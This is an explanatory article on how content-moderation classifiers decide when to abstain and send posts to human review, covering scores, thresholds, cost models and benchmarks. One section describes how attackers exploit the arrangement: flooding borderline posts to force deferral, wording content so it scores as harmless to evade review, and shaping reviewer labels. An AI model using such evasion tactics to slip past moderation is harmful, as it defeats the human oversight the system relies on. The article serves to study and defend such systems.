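# Sending uncertain content to human review: how classifiers decide to abstain, and how attackers exploit it

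## What it means to send uncertain content to a person

Content moderation means deciding which posts, images and messages may stay on an online service and which break its rules. Large services receive far more material than their staff can review, so they pass most of it through a content classifier, a model trained on examples that people have labelled. The classifier takes in an item, such as the text of a comment or the pixels of a photograph, and outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely the item is to break a particular rule.

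Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses one model to predict whether a post is hate speech and a separate system to decide whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a review team, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). Otherwise, the system leaves the post up. Meta sends reviewers posts whose sentiment is unclear, whose language is complex or whose imagery depends too much on context, according to its account of how it ranks content for review.

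Moderation systems usually set two cut-offs on the classifier's score. Posts scoring below the lower one stay up, posts above the upper one come down, and those in between, in the review band, go to a person. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) describe this as existing practice and criticise it for ignoring how busy the reviewers are. A classifier abstains when it makes no automatic decision. Researchers also write that it "rejects" or "defers" the item. "Rejects" can mislead newcomers, because a rejected post is one the classifier has left undecided, and it may stay online.

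A classifier's abstention region is the set of inputs on which it abstains. A score is only one way to define that region. The pipeline in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) instead compares the actions it would take on clean English and mixed-language versions of the same message, and sends the message to review if they differ.

### Counting what the classifier decides

Take an imaginary platform that receives 100,000 posts a day, of which 1,500 normally fall in the review band. Suppose that a panel with unlimited time later worked out the right answer for every post, and that one day's tally came to this:

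| What the system did | Posts | Break the rule | Do not break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left up automatically | 95,500 | 300 | 95,200 |
| Removed automatically | 3,000 | 2,850 | 150 |
| Sent to review | 1,500 | 600 | 900 |
| Total | 100,000 | 3,750 | 96,250 |

Coverage is the share of posts that the classifier decides without a person, here 98,500 out of 100,000, or 98.5%. Selective risk is the error rate among those posts. The classifier missed 300 violations and removed 150 innocent posts, so its selective risk is 450 out of 98,500, or about 0.46%. If the platform had left up every post in the review band, it would have made 600 more mistakes, and the error rate over all posts would have been 1.05%.

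*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines both quantities formally. A selective classifier is a pair of functions: f gives an item x its label, and g(x) is 1 if the classifier decides x and 0 if it abstains. The paper also allows values of g(x) in between, for a classifier that abstains at random. Coverage is E[g(x)], the average of g over the stream of items. Selective risk is E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)], where y is the true label and the loss ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The platform can only estimate these two quantities from a sample that someone has labelled.

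Sending less content to human review usually raises the error rate on the content the classifier decides itself. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) set an image classifier different error limits on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. With a limit of 1%, it decided 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a limit of 5%, it decided 96% and got 4.9% wrong. The figures will differ for comment sections, which are messier than these photographs, but the error rate will still rise with the share decided wherever the confidence score helps identify likely mistakes.

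A low selective risk can also make a system look better than it is. Most posts on the imaginary platform are harmless, so a classifier that left up all 100,000 would have an error rate of only 3.75%. The 300 missed violations are a small share of the 98,500 decisions, but they are 8% of all the rule-breaking posts that arrived that day. Selective risk also gives a missed threat the same weight as a wrongly deleted joke.

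A classifier is well calibrated if about 40% of the posts it scores at 0.4 break the rule, and likewise at every other score. In the table, 600 of the 1,500 posts in the band were violations, so a calibrated classifier's scores for that group would average about 0.40. An average of 0.70 would mean that the scores were too high.

Real scores can be very inaccurate. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested a cheap, unnamed commercial model on 142,658 public comments from a collection that records what share of human raters called each comment toxic. Where the model gave a probability of 0.97, on average only 49% of raters had called the comment toxic. Refitting the scores halved the average discrepancy on ordinary traffic, to 0.13. This is a demanding test, because a model can match the majority verdict on a comment and still be far from the share of raters who gave that verdict.

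A badly calibrated classifier can still send the right posts to reviewers. If a platform can review only a fixed number of posts, the order of their scores determines which ones are reviewed, and most standard corrections change the scores without reordering them. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) found in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that such corrections therefore do little to close the gap between a real selective classifier and an ideal one, which would accept all its correct answers before any of its wrong ones. Calibration matters more when someone has to interpret a score as a probability and use it to set a cut-off.

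### Two kinds of uncertainty

A score in the middle of the range may have quite different causes. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) separates two of them for toxic comments. Model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, comes from gaps in the training data, as when a comment contains a new slang word or an odd misspelling. More labelled examples will remove it. Data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from the item and the people who label it. More examples will not remove it, because raters understand the same comment or guideline differently. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) organises its survey of abstention around a parallel pair of terms. In novelty rejection, a model abstains because its training data contained little or nothing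 like the input, and in ambiguity rejection, it abstains because the right label is unclear.

More training data cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from missing context. A classifier that receives only the words "You know what happens on Friday" cannot tell whether they are a threat or a reminder about a birthday party, however many messages it has trained on. A reviewer who can open the rest of the conversation may be able to tell in seconds. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a message about an event that took place outside the platform, and also lists irony and vague, frequently revised guidelines as difficulties. In the mathematical model of Lykouris and Weng, the classifier works from a limited set of features, and the reason to ask a person is that reviewers can tell apart posts that share those features but differ in how harmful they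 are. Such uncertainty is therefore "irreducible" only given the information the classifier receives.

Their model goes further and assumes that the reviewer always finds the true answer. Kivlichan and colleagues make the same assumption in their tests, where a simulated moderator labels every comment correctly. This is reasonable for the birthday message, but much less so for a comment on which informed people disagree even after reading all the available context. Reviewing such a comment produces a decision by someone with the authority to make it, which may be the most that review can achieve.

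Sometimes content is uncertain because the rule is unclear. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) let a language model choose among four answers: the item breaks the rule, it does not, the evidence is inconclusive, or the definition is inconclusive. Inconclusive evidence goes to a senior reviewer, while an inconclusive definition prompts new guidelines or retraining. They call the second case epistemic, which stretches the word, because more examples will not resolve the doubt until somebody decides how the rule applies to cases its writers never considered.

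Whether the two-way split works in practice is disputed. *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) cites findings that the usual estimates of the two parts correlate strongly, and notes that disagreement over a post can come from conflicting values, missing context, unclear policy, a badly formed item or carelessness. A classifier's output alone isn't enough to identify the cause. The distinction is still useful because a platform can use it to decide whether to collect more labels, show reviewers more context or rewrite the rule.

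A confident score does not mean that people would agree. One comment in Yadav's data reads "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain"; the model scored it 0.96, but 59% of raters called it toxic. Across the collection, the model's uncertainty had almost no correlation with human disagreement (−0.04). A review band based on that score would therefore let many contested comments through without a person reading them.

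Whether platforms should send contested comments to review depends on what review is for. Yadav assumes a penalty of 5 for a missed toxic comment, 1 for a wrong removal and 0.5 for a review. If a comment splits the raters evenly, removing it has an expected penalty of 0.5, so reviewing it is no better. When Yadav chose comments for review by a signal of human disagreement, the total penalty was about the same as when he chose them at random. Someone who wants human judgement on satire and reclaimed slurs still has good reason to send contested comments to review.

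### How far the reviewers' time goes

The imaginary platform's reviewers can handle 2,000 posts a day. The review band takes up 1,500, and the other 500 are a random sample of the 98,500 automatic decisions. Lykouris and Weng stress that only posts sent to review receive human labels, so without this sample the platform would learn nothing about its mistakes outside the band. At the error rate in the table, reviewers would find two or three mistakes a day in the sample. After a month they would have found about 70, enough to estimate the error rate to within roughly a quarter of its value, provided that the reviewers themselves are right.

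Lykouris and Weng argue against setting aside review capacity for labelling, because it cannot adjust as the number of posts rises and falls, and may go to waste. Their algorithm instead sends reviewers the posts whose labels would most improve later decisions. This probably improves the classifier faster, but unlike the random 500, a sample chosen this way doesn't give a direct estimate of how often the automatic decisions are wrong.

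The spare capacity is also easily used up. If 500 more posts land in the band, reviewers have no time left for random checks. The platform can then no longer see its own errors, though the queue still looks healthy because no post has to wait.

The example assumes more review capacity per post than the largest services have. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook's figures for spring 2023, when it had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. Each reviewer would have to review about 2,700 posts a day to cover 2% of them, the share the imaginary platform can review. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) documented that Facebook has at times told users who reported a post that it had too many reports to review theirs.

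Human review capacity also changes over time. Meta employees told The Guardian in November 2026 that the company had cut some moderation teams to a half or a third of their former size, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026). Meta replied that its newest systems made 13% fewer mistakes on average than human reviewers in internal tests, but no outsider has verified that figure. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, that people will still make the most complex and high-impact decisions.

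### Who might exploit the arrangement

In forced deferral, an outsider tries to make the system abstain on items it would otherwise decide. For example, a group floods the platform with borderline posts on the eve of an election, and urgent cases wait behind them. In review evasion, an outsider tries to get a wrong automatic decision that is confident enough that no person looks, as when a fraudster words an advertisement so that it scores as plainly harmless. Other outsiders try to shape the labels that reviewers supply. They post abuse built around a neighbourhood's name until reviewers, by rightly removing each post, have taught the classifier to treat the name itself as abusive. The operator can also use "uncertain" as a pretext, for instance by marking criticism of a large advertiser for review and leaving it in a queue nobody reads.

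The openings for outsiders are publicly documented. Meta's *How technology detects violations* states that people will keep trying to evade its technology, and the company's page on review priorities says that it uses every reviewer's decision for training, which gives outsiders a reason to influence those decisions. There is less public evidence of operators feigning uncertainty as a pretext. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that some of the Meta employees who spoke to The Guardian suggested that opaque AI systems can obscure contentious moderation decisions. Meta denied any political bias. The employees were complaining about automated moderation and did not accuse the company of pretending to be unsure.

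## Confidence scores and the thresholds for review

Forced deferral and review evasion both work by moving an item's score across a threshold. How easily an outsider can do this depends on what the score measures and where the operator sets the thresholds. These two choices also determine which items reviewers see when nobody is attacking.

### What the common scores measure

The most common confidence score is the probability the classifier gives to its highest-scoring label. A classifier with several labels usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns its raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. The largest of these is called the softmax response. A model that gives 0.7 to "harassment", 0.2 to "no violation" and 0.1 to "spam" has a softmax response of 0.7.

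Entropy, −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ, takes all the probabilities into account. It is 0 when one label has all the probability and largest when all labels are equally likely. The two scores can rank posts differently for review. Suppose a classifier with five labels splits one post evenly between two of them, and gives another post 0.6 on one label and 0.1 on each of the other four. The first post is less certain by softmax response (0.5 against 0.6), but the second is less certain by entropy (1.77 bits against 1). Neither score accounts for the action each label leads to. If the first post is split between harassment and hate speech, and the platform removes both, a reviewer has little to add. A platform can avoid that review by adding up the probabilities of all labels that lead to the same action before it computes a score.

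With only two labels, softmax response, entropy and the variance p(1 − p) all rank posts in the same order, by how far p is from 0.5, and any error in p affects all three. Rabanser (2025) notes in his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, that softmax response tends to be overconfident on ambiguous or unrecognisable inputs. This is partly because the softmax must divide a total of 1 among the classifier's labels, none of which means "unlike anything in the training data".

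An ensemble offers more information. The operator trains several copies of the classifier from different random starting points and looks at how far their outputs spread. If p̄ is the average of the copies' probabilities, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pₘ(1 − pₘ) + variance of pₘ

where pₘ is the output of copy m. Take ten copies that all output 0.5 for a post. The average is 0.5, the total on the left is 0.25, and the spread is zero. If five copies output 0.1 and five output 0.9, the average and the total are the same, but 0.16 of the 0.25 now comes from the spread. More training data might settle the second post, whereas the first looks like one that people would dispute. An operator who used only the spread would never send the first post to review.

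Copies trained on the same comments can also make the same mistakes. If none of those comments contained a new slur, all ten copies may give it a score of 0.02. Theorists consider every classifier in a family that fits the labelled data, not just ten, and have the system abstain wherever any two disagree.

Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with less computation. It runs one network many times, randomly switching off part of it each time, and measures how much the output varies. The repeated runs don't always improve the results. Geifman and El-Yaniv found almost no difference between dropout and softmax response on small photographs. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, when each method classified 60% of the images and abstained on the rest, softmax response had an error rate of 10% and dropout had one of more than 20%.

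Instead of deriving confidence from a finished classifier, an operator can train the decision to abstain. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, built a network with a shared body and three outputs, or heads. The first predicts the label. The second, the selection head, produces a number between 0 and 1, and the network abstains unless that number exceeds 0.5. Training minimises

error among the selected examples + λ · max(0, c − coverage)²

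where c is the coverage the operator wants and λ, which they set to 32, controls the penalty for falling short. The third head predicts a label for every training example and has no role after training. Without it, the network would concentrate on the selected examples before it had learned basic features, and would fit the wrong ones.

This design means the network can specialise in the cases it will decide itself. But it specialises for one value of c, so an operator who wants to review twice as much would ideally retrain it. The selection head also learns from the same examples as the rest of the network, so it gets no direct information about content missing from them.

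A different kind of score measures similarity to past decisions. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li et al., 2026) describes a system from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu that compares each new post with a library of 40,000 decided cases and retrieves the 16 closest. Each retrieved case votes for its own label if it is similar enough to the post, and if none is, the post goes to a human reviewer. This catches content without precedent but is much weaker when precedents conflict, because a nine-to-seven vote still produces an automatic decision. Conflicting precedents lead to review only when the labels tie in both votes and average similarity, which never happened in the tests.

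### Comparing scores with a risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve shows how well a confidence score separates a classifier's mistakes from its correct answers. To draw one, a tester sorts a labelled test set by confidence and calculates the error rate among the most confident 10% of items, then the most confident 20%, and so on up to the whole set. The horizontal axis shows coverage, the share of items included, and the vertical axis shows selective risk, the error rate among those items. With a good score, the curve stays low until coverage is high.

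The *SelectiveNet* experiments on CIFAR-10, the benchmark of small photographs, give these points on three curves:

| Images decided | Error, softmax response | Error, dropout | Error, selection head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% | 6.79% |
| 95% | 4.55% | 4.58% | 4.16% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.92% | 2.43% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 1.08% | 0.86% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.43% | 0.32% |

The selection head did best at every coverage below 100%, but the absolute gain was small. On 10,000 images at 80% coverage, it would make 69 mistakes, compared with 84 for softmax response.

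The curve also shows how many mistakes each further batch of reviews would correct. With softmax response, the network made 6.79 mistakes per 100 images when it classified every image, and 4.32 when it abstained on the least confident 5%. A reviewer would therefore correct about 2.5 of those five images. Of the images added to review when coverage fell from 80% to 70%, the network misclassified only about one in 18. Whether those are worth reviewing depends on what reviews and mistakes cost.

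Two classifiers' curves can cross, so it is risky to choose between them by a single summary figure. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, compared 523 ImageNet classifiers. One of them, EfficientNet-V2-XL, had a higher overall accuracy than ViT-B/32-SAM and a better average over the whole curve. Yet its accuracy on the images it decided did not exceed 95% at any threshold, because too many of its mistakes were among its most confident answers. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% whenever it decided less than half of the images. An operator who needed accuracy above 95% would therefore have to choose ViT-B/32-SAM over EfficientNet-V2-XL, even though it is worse on both overall measures.

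Their paper also shows how a score can be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to abstain. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. A's confidence is accurate on average, but it is the same for right and wrong answers, so no threshold can separate them. B is poorly calibrated, but abstaining whenever its confidence is below 0.5 removes all its mistakes.

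Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling, a calibration method that divides the classifier's raw outputs by a single fitted number before the softmax, often improved the ranking too. The number of labels explains why this differs from the finding that standard corrections leave the order of the scores unchanged. With many labels, the top probability after scaling depends on all the outputs, so two images can swap places. With two labels, it depends only on the difference between the two outputs, and dividing every difference by the same number preserves their order. Temperature scaling therefore cannot improve the ranking for a classifier that scores posts against a single rule.

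### Setting the band by cost

Once an operator has a usable probability p that a post breaks the rule, it can set the review band by comparing expected costs. Suppose that leaving up a violation costs 10, removing an innocent post costs 5 and a review costs 1, in whatever unit the operator likes. Suppose also, for now, that reviewers are always right. The expected cost of each action is then:

- leave the post up: 10p
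- remove it: 5(1 − p)
- send it to review: 1

Review is cheapest when 1 is less than both 10p and 5(1 − p), which means when p is between 0.10 and 0.80. A post at 0.3 would cost 3 to leave up, 3.5 to remove and 1 to review. At 0.05, leaving the post up costs 0.5, which is less than a review, even though one such post in twenty breaks the rule. With a for the cost of a miss, b for a wrongful removal and r for a review, the band is

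r/a < p < 1 − r/b

The reasoning goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition in the 1950s and published the general trade-off between errors and abstentions in 1970. His version gives both kinds of error the same penalty. If an error has a penalty of 1 and abstaining has a penalty of c, the two-label rule in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) abstains when p lies between c and 1 − c. If correct automatic decisions also carry a penalty, only the extra penalties for abstaining and for erring, relative to a correct decision, matter, according to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018).

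Different rules need different bands. If the penalty for missing a violent threat is 100 and the other penalties stay the same, the band runs from 0.01 to 0.80. For spam, where the penalty for a miss might be 2, it runs from 0.50 to 0.80. The penalties in Yadav's test give a band from 0.10 to 0.50, so a comment that splits raters evenly is at its upper edge.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they misjudge a share e of violating posts and the same share of acceptable ones, the expected cost of a review is r + e · [ap + b(1 − p)], where the second term is the expected cost of their errors. With an error rate of 10% and the original costs, that is 1 + p + 0.5(1 − p), or 1.5 + 0.5p. Leaving the post up has a higher expected cost than review when p is above 1.5/9.5, about 0.16, and removing it does when p is below 3.5/5.5, about 0.64. The band shrinks from both ends, and more from the top, because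 the reviewer now sometimes reinstates a violation at a cost of 10.

| Cost of a review | Reviewers' error rate | Review band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.10 to 0.80 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.16 to 0.64 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.22 to 0.50 |
| 2 | 0% | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.26 to 0.45 |
| 1 | 35% | none |
| 3.33 | 0% | none |

The band vanishes at the point where removing a post and leaving it up cost the same. With the original costs that point is p = 1/3, and either action costs 3.33 there. It is the post for which a correct answer is worth most, so if a review doesn't pay there, it doesn't pay anywhere. In general, no post is worth reviewing once

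r ≥ (1 − 2e) · ab/(a + b)

A platform whose reviewers guessed at random, with e = 0.5, should send them nothing, even if they worked for free.

All this assumes that p is a true probability. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, and cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which Chow's rule performed badly when the estimates were far from the true values. Fumera's group proposed a separate threshold for each class instead.

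The operator only needs to know which side of a threshold a post's true probability falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* notes that if the upper threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. To set that threshold, the operator can have people label a sample of posts at various scores and find the score at which 80% are violations. But in Yadav's test, a nominal 0.97 corresponded on average to a true probability of 0.49. A post with that probability belongs well inside the review band, but the system would remove it automatically.

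### Quotas and error limits

Many operators would struggle to say how many wrongly deleted jokes are as bad as one missed threat. Geifman and El-Yaniv raise the same problem for self-driving cars, where someone would have to quantify the harm of disengaging the autopilot. An operator can instead set a number that is easier to choose, such as the number of reviews or the error rate.

A quota fixes the share of posts that go to review. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes an earlier method of this kind by Pietraszek, which minimises cost while keeping the share of abstentions below a limit. An operator that has even rough cost estimates should fill the quota with the posts for which review reduces expected cost the most. At costs of 10 and 5, a post with p = 0.2 has an expected cost of 2 without review and a post with p = 0.7 has an expected cost of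 1.5, so the first should go to review before the second. Ranking posts by closeness to 0.5 would reverse that order.

Meeting the quota requires setting the threshold on fresh data. Geifman and El-Yaniv chose a softmax-response threshold on the training images so that the network would decide 75% of them, but it decided only 64% of new images. A network is usually more confident on examples it has trained on, so the share sent to review grew from the planned 25% to 36%. Their remedy is to collect recent items, which need no labels, sort them by score and put the threshold at the percentile that matches the quota. With 10,000 recent posts and a quota of 1.5%, sampling error would be about 0.3 percentage points at 99% confidence. On the imaginary platform, that is 300 posts a day more or fewer than planned.

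A quota limits the reviewers' workload but not the number of mistakes. If the number of borderline posts doubles, the system decides the excess posts without human review, unless the operator changes the thresholds as the queue grows.

With a guaranteed error rate, the operator fixes the selective risk and accepts whatever coverage results. The 2017 algorithm by Geifman and El-Yaniv takes a finished classifier, any confidence score, a target error rate, a sample of m labelled items and a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail. It then searches for a threshold:

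1. Sort the sample by confidence.
2. Try the confidence of the item in the middle as the threshold, and count the mistakes among the n items at or above it.
3. Work out how high the true error rate could be in view of that count. If there were s mistakes, the bound is the value of b that solves Σ C(n, i) bⁱ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ/k, with the sum running from i = 0 to s. At a true error rate of b, a sample with s mistakes or fewer would turn up only with probability δ/k.
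4. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold so that the system decides more. Otherwise raise it.
5. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time, for k = log₂ m rounds (rounded up).

The algorithm divides δ by k because each round is another chance for a lucky sample to make the error rate look too low. With 5,000 labelled items there are 13 rounds. At δ = 0.001, even a classifier that made no mistakes would have to decide roughly 940 items in the sample before the algorithm could guarantee an error rate below 1%.

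On the small photographs, the threshold for a 1% guarantee gave an error rate of 0.79% on the sample, about 31 mistakes in 3,900 images, which left a safety margin of 0.21 percentage points. For all six targets tested, from 1% to 6%, the error on separate test images stayed below the bound. On ImageNet, the method could guarantee an error rate of 2% while deciding almost 60% of the images, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses.

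The guarantee holds only if future items come from the same source as the labelled sample. New slang can break that assumption, and an attacker who chooses his own inputs certainly does. If the score ranks items badly, the bound can also be far from the target, so the operator has to check the bound the algorithm returns.

The imaginary platform would comfortably meet an overall error limit of 1% despite missing 8% of violations. Setting separate limits for violations and innocent posts addresses this problem. In *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026) seek to minimize abstention while keeping both the share of violations missed and the share of innocent posts wrongly removed within limits.

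The method learns two regions. One contains the posts that could plausibly be violations and must include all but a small share of the true violations. The other contains the posts that could plausibly be innocent and must include all but a small share of the innocent ones. A post in just one region gets that region's label, and a post in both goes to review. If the operator has a single score for each post, the two regions reduce to two thresholds. To limit misses to 2%, the operator sets the lower threshold so that only 2% of violations score below it. To limit wrongful removals to 0.1%, the operator sets the upper threshold so that only 0.1% of innocent posts score above it.

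The imaginary platform misses 300 of its 3,750 violations. To meet the 2% limit it may miss only 75, so it would have to lower the threshold until another 225 violations fall into the review band. Innocent posts with similar scores would also go to review, and the platform can't know how many until it looks at the scores. It needs this review to meet both limits at once, because without it, fewer misses usually mean more wrongful removals.

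Kalan and colleagues prove that the unnecessary part of the review band shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labelled examples, and that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case. The error limits are harder to verify for the rarer class. A random sample of 10,000 posts from the imaginary platform would contain about 375 violations, and halving the uncertainty about the miss rate would take a sample four times as large.

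In one constructed case, a rule that exactly meets both limits needs no review, while any rule that stays strictly below them must send every item to review. The basic method therefore lets a rule exceed the limits slightly. Neither limit prevents mistakes from falling mainly on one group of users.

### Reviewing uncertain comments or toxic ones

Some moderation teams review the posts with the highest harm scores, and others might prefer to review those the classifier is least certain about. Kivlichan and colleagues compared the two policies for toxic comments. They trained their models on Wikipedia discussion pages from 2004 to 2015, where 9.6% of comments were toxic. They tested the models on Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 English-language news sites, where 2.5% were toxic. The test on news sites simulates a platform whose traffic differs from its classifier's training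 data.

Every model was a version of BERT, a widely used language model, with one of five methods for estimating uncertainty, including dropout and an ensemble of ten. Each model sent between 0.1% and 20% of comments to the simulated moderator. One policy sent the comments with the highest probability p of being toxic, and the other sent those with the highest p(1 − p).

The comparison uses a measure they call review efficiency, the share of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong. Since their moderator never errs, the combined system's accuracy is the model's own accuracy plus the share of comments reviewed times the review efficiency. Suppose a model is right on 92% of comments and sends 5% to review, and it would have got half of those wrong. The combined accuracy is then 92% + 5% × 0.5 = 94.5%.

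Choosing comments for review by the model's uncertainty instead of their toxicity score raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. The model has already classified most of the highest-scoring comments correctly, so a moderator who reads them mainly confirms its decisions. On the Wikipedia comments, switching to uncertainty improved the combined system of model and moderators more than any change of model did, at every share of review tested. The measure was the probability that the system ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, which rose by about 0.01. That gain is small, but the models already reached about 0.97 without moderators.

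When moderators reviewed a large share of the comments, the toxicity policy became more efficient than the uncertainty policy. This is because the models' errors were more often false alarms than missed toxic comments, and a moderator who reads nearly everything the model calls toxic will find most of the false alarms. On the news sites, where toxic comments are rarer, this happened at a smaller share. Even then, the uncertainty policy gave the better combined ranking.

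The models performed much worse after the move to news comments. The probability that the plain version of BERT ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one fell from 0.97 to 0.78. Its accuracy rose from 92% to 96%, but a model that labeled nothing toxic would have been right 97.5% of the time.

These results support reviewing uncertain comments when the classifier may act on all the others. If only a person may remove a post, the system can either leave it up, with an expected loss of 10p, or send it to review, with a loss of 1, so there is no upper threshold. The benefit of review grows with p, so when reviews are limited, it is best to start with the posts most likely to be toxic, which is the policy that did worse in the study. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest reviewing a mixture of toxic and uncertain comments in this situation. They did not test either policy with real moderators, who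 get tired, make mistakes, and find some comments harder than others in ways the score doesn't reflect.

### When the rules leave the answer open

A classifier can be certain about what an image shows even when nobody could say whether the image breaks the rules. For example, a photograph of a severe injury may be acceptable in medical teaching material for adults but forbidden in a channel for children. In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that read both images and text recognise such cases. They broke down the public policies of Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 elementary rules and 92 relations between rules, such as an exception that overrides a ban. They assembled 2,166 image-and-text cases involving nudity, dangerous behaviour or graphic injury.

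A case is "decidable" if the evidence leads to a single outcome under the policy, and "underdetermined" if missing context could change that outcome. The missing context was the audience (general or children) or the purpose (none, medical, educational or public safety). Of the 2,166 cases, 1,248 (58%) were underdetermined. The researchers chose that proportion for the test, so it doesn't show how common such posts are on a real platform.

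Ten models received the policy, the image and the text, and had to say whether each case was decidable or underdetermined. The main measure, macro-F1, combines precision and recall for each of the two answers and averages the results. Human experts scored 88.9 on a subset of the cases. The best model, the small open-source Qwen3-VL-4B, scored 64.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.6, GPT-5.4 scored 51.7 and Gemini-3.1 scored 38.6. With this mix of cases, tossing a coin would score about 50, and always answering "underdetermined" would score about 37.

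Spelling out the relevant rules and their relations raised most models' scores slightly, by at most 5.5 points, but lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.8. Asking the models to reason before they answered had even less effect, and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 4.4 points. Lack of access to the rules therefore doesn't explain most of the failure.

The researchers suggest that the stronger commercial models force a decision when they should leave the case open. On cases that the text and image could not settle even together, GPT-5.4 was right 10.6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 7.4%, while another small open model, InternVL3.5-8B, reached 55.3%. Results on cases that either the text or the image alone would settle weaken this evidence. InternVL3.5-8B was right on only 1.7% of them, so its high score probably comes from labeling almost everything underdetermined. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also did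 poorly on these cases, at 16.2% and 8.2%, which a simple tendency to force decisions would not explain. The overall scores are a better reason to doubt that these models, all available by early 2026, could decide for themselves when to refer a case to a person.

Supplying the missing audience and purpose solved only part of the problem. With that context, the best model scored 67.1 on whether the content complied with the policy. But no model judged every version of a case correctly in more than 35.4% of cases, while the experts did so in 84.2%. A model that gets the medical version right and the children's version wrong may be responding only to the image and not to the context.

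To label the benchmark, the researchers ran two commercial models twice on each case and sent the case to experts if any of the four answers differed. They also had people check 300 of the unanimous cases to catch any errors the models shared. A platform that sends posts to review when its models disagree could also have people check a sample of the posts on which the models agree.

An underdetermined case doesn't always belong in the review band. If 70% of posts with a certain kind of image are violations once the context is known, a calibrated classifier would score them 0.7, and with costs of 10, 5 and 1 they would go to review. If the share is 95%, removing them all has a lower expected cost than review, although one in twenty will be a legitimate post, such as a first-aid lesson. As with the message about Friday, review helps only if the reviewer can see the missing context.

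## Version spaces and the region the data leave undetermined

A confidence score describes one trained classifier, or a few copies. Many other classifiers may fit the same labelled posts just as well but give a new post the opposite label. Under strict assumptions, a system that abstains whenever any two of these classifiers disagree never makes a mistake, which no threshold on a score can guarantee. But it may send many posts to review, and for some very simple rules it sends all of them.

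### Deciding only where all consistent classifiers agree

The theory fixes a family F of candidate classifiers before looking at any data. F might contain every rule of the form "remove the post if links make up more than a share t of its text", one for each value of t. Given labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ), the version space V is the set of candidates that get every example right:

V = {h in F : h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i}

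The undetermined region, also called the disagreement region, is the set of inputs on which at least two members of V give different labels:

DIS(V) = {x : h(x) ≠ h′(x) for some h and h′ in V}

These posts lack labelled examples that would settle how to classify them, whereas the "underdetermined" cases in the RuleSafe-VL benchmark lacked context, such as the intended audience.

El-Yaniv and Wiener propose a rule they call the consistent selective strategy. The system picks any classifier in V, uses it outside the undetermined region and abstains inside it. It doesn't matter which classifier it picks, since all of them agree outside the region.

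The abstention rule assumes that the true rule belongs to F and that every label is correct. The true rule then fits every example, so it is in V. Outside the undetermined region, all members of V agree with the true rule, so every label the system gives there is correct. Its selective risk is exactly zero, however few examples it has seen. El-Yaniv and Wiener call this perfect learning.

They also prove that no error-free method can decide more posts. Suppose another method, trained on the same examples, decides a post x₀ inside the undetermined region. Two members of V, h₁ and h₂, disagree about x₀. Say the method's label matches h₁. Now suppose h₂ is the true rule on a platform where x₀ turns up occasionally and all other posts are copies of the training examples. Training on this platform has some chance of producing exactly the same labelled examples as before. The method would then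 produce the same rule and get x₀ wrong, so it isn't error-free. The argument applies to any method that decides a post in the region, including one that puts a threshold on a confidence score.

It does not apply to rules that accept a small risk of error, and these can decide far more. For a finite family, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the undetermined share of new posts is at most

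(|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

where |F| is the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, that is 7%. For a classifier that fits the examples and decides everything, the standard bound on the error rate contains only the logarithm of |F|, and comes to about 0.1%. On the imaginary platform with 100,000 posts a day, the error-free rule might need up to 7,000 reviews to prevent about 100 mistakes.

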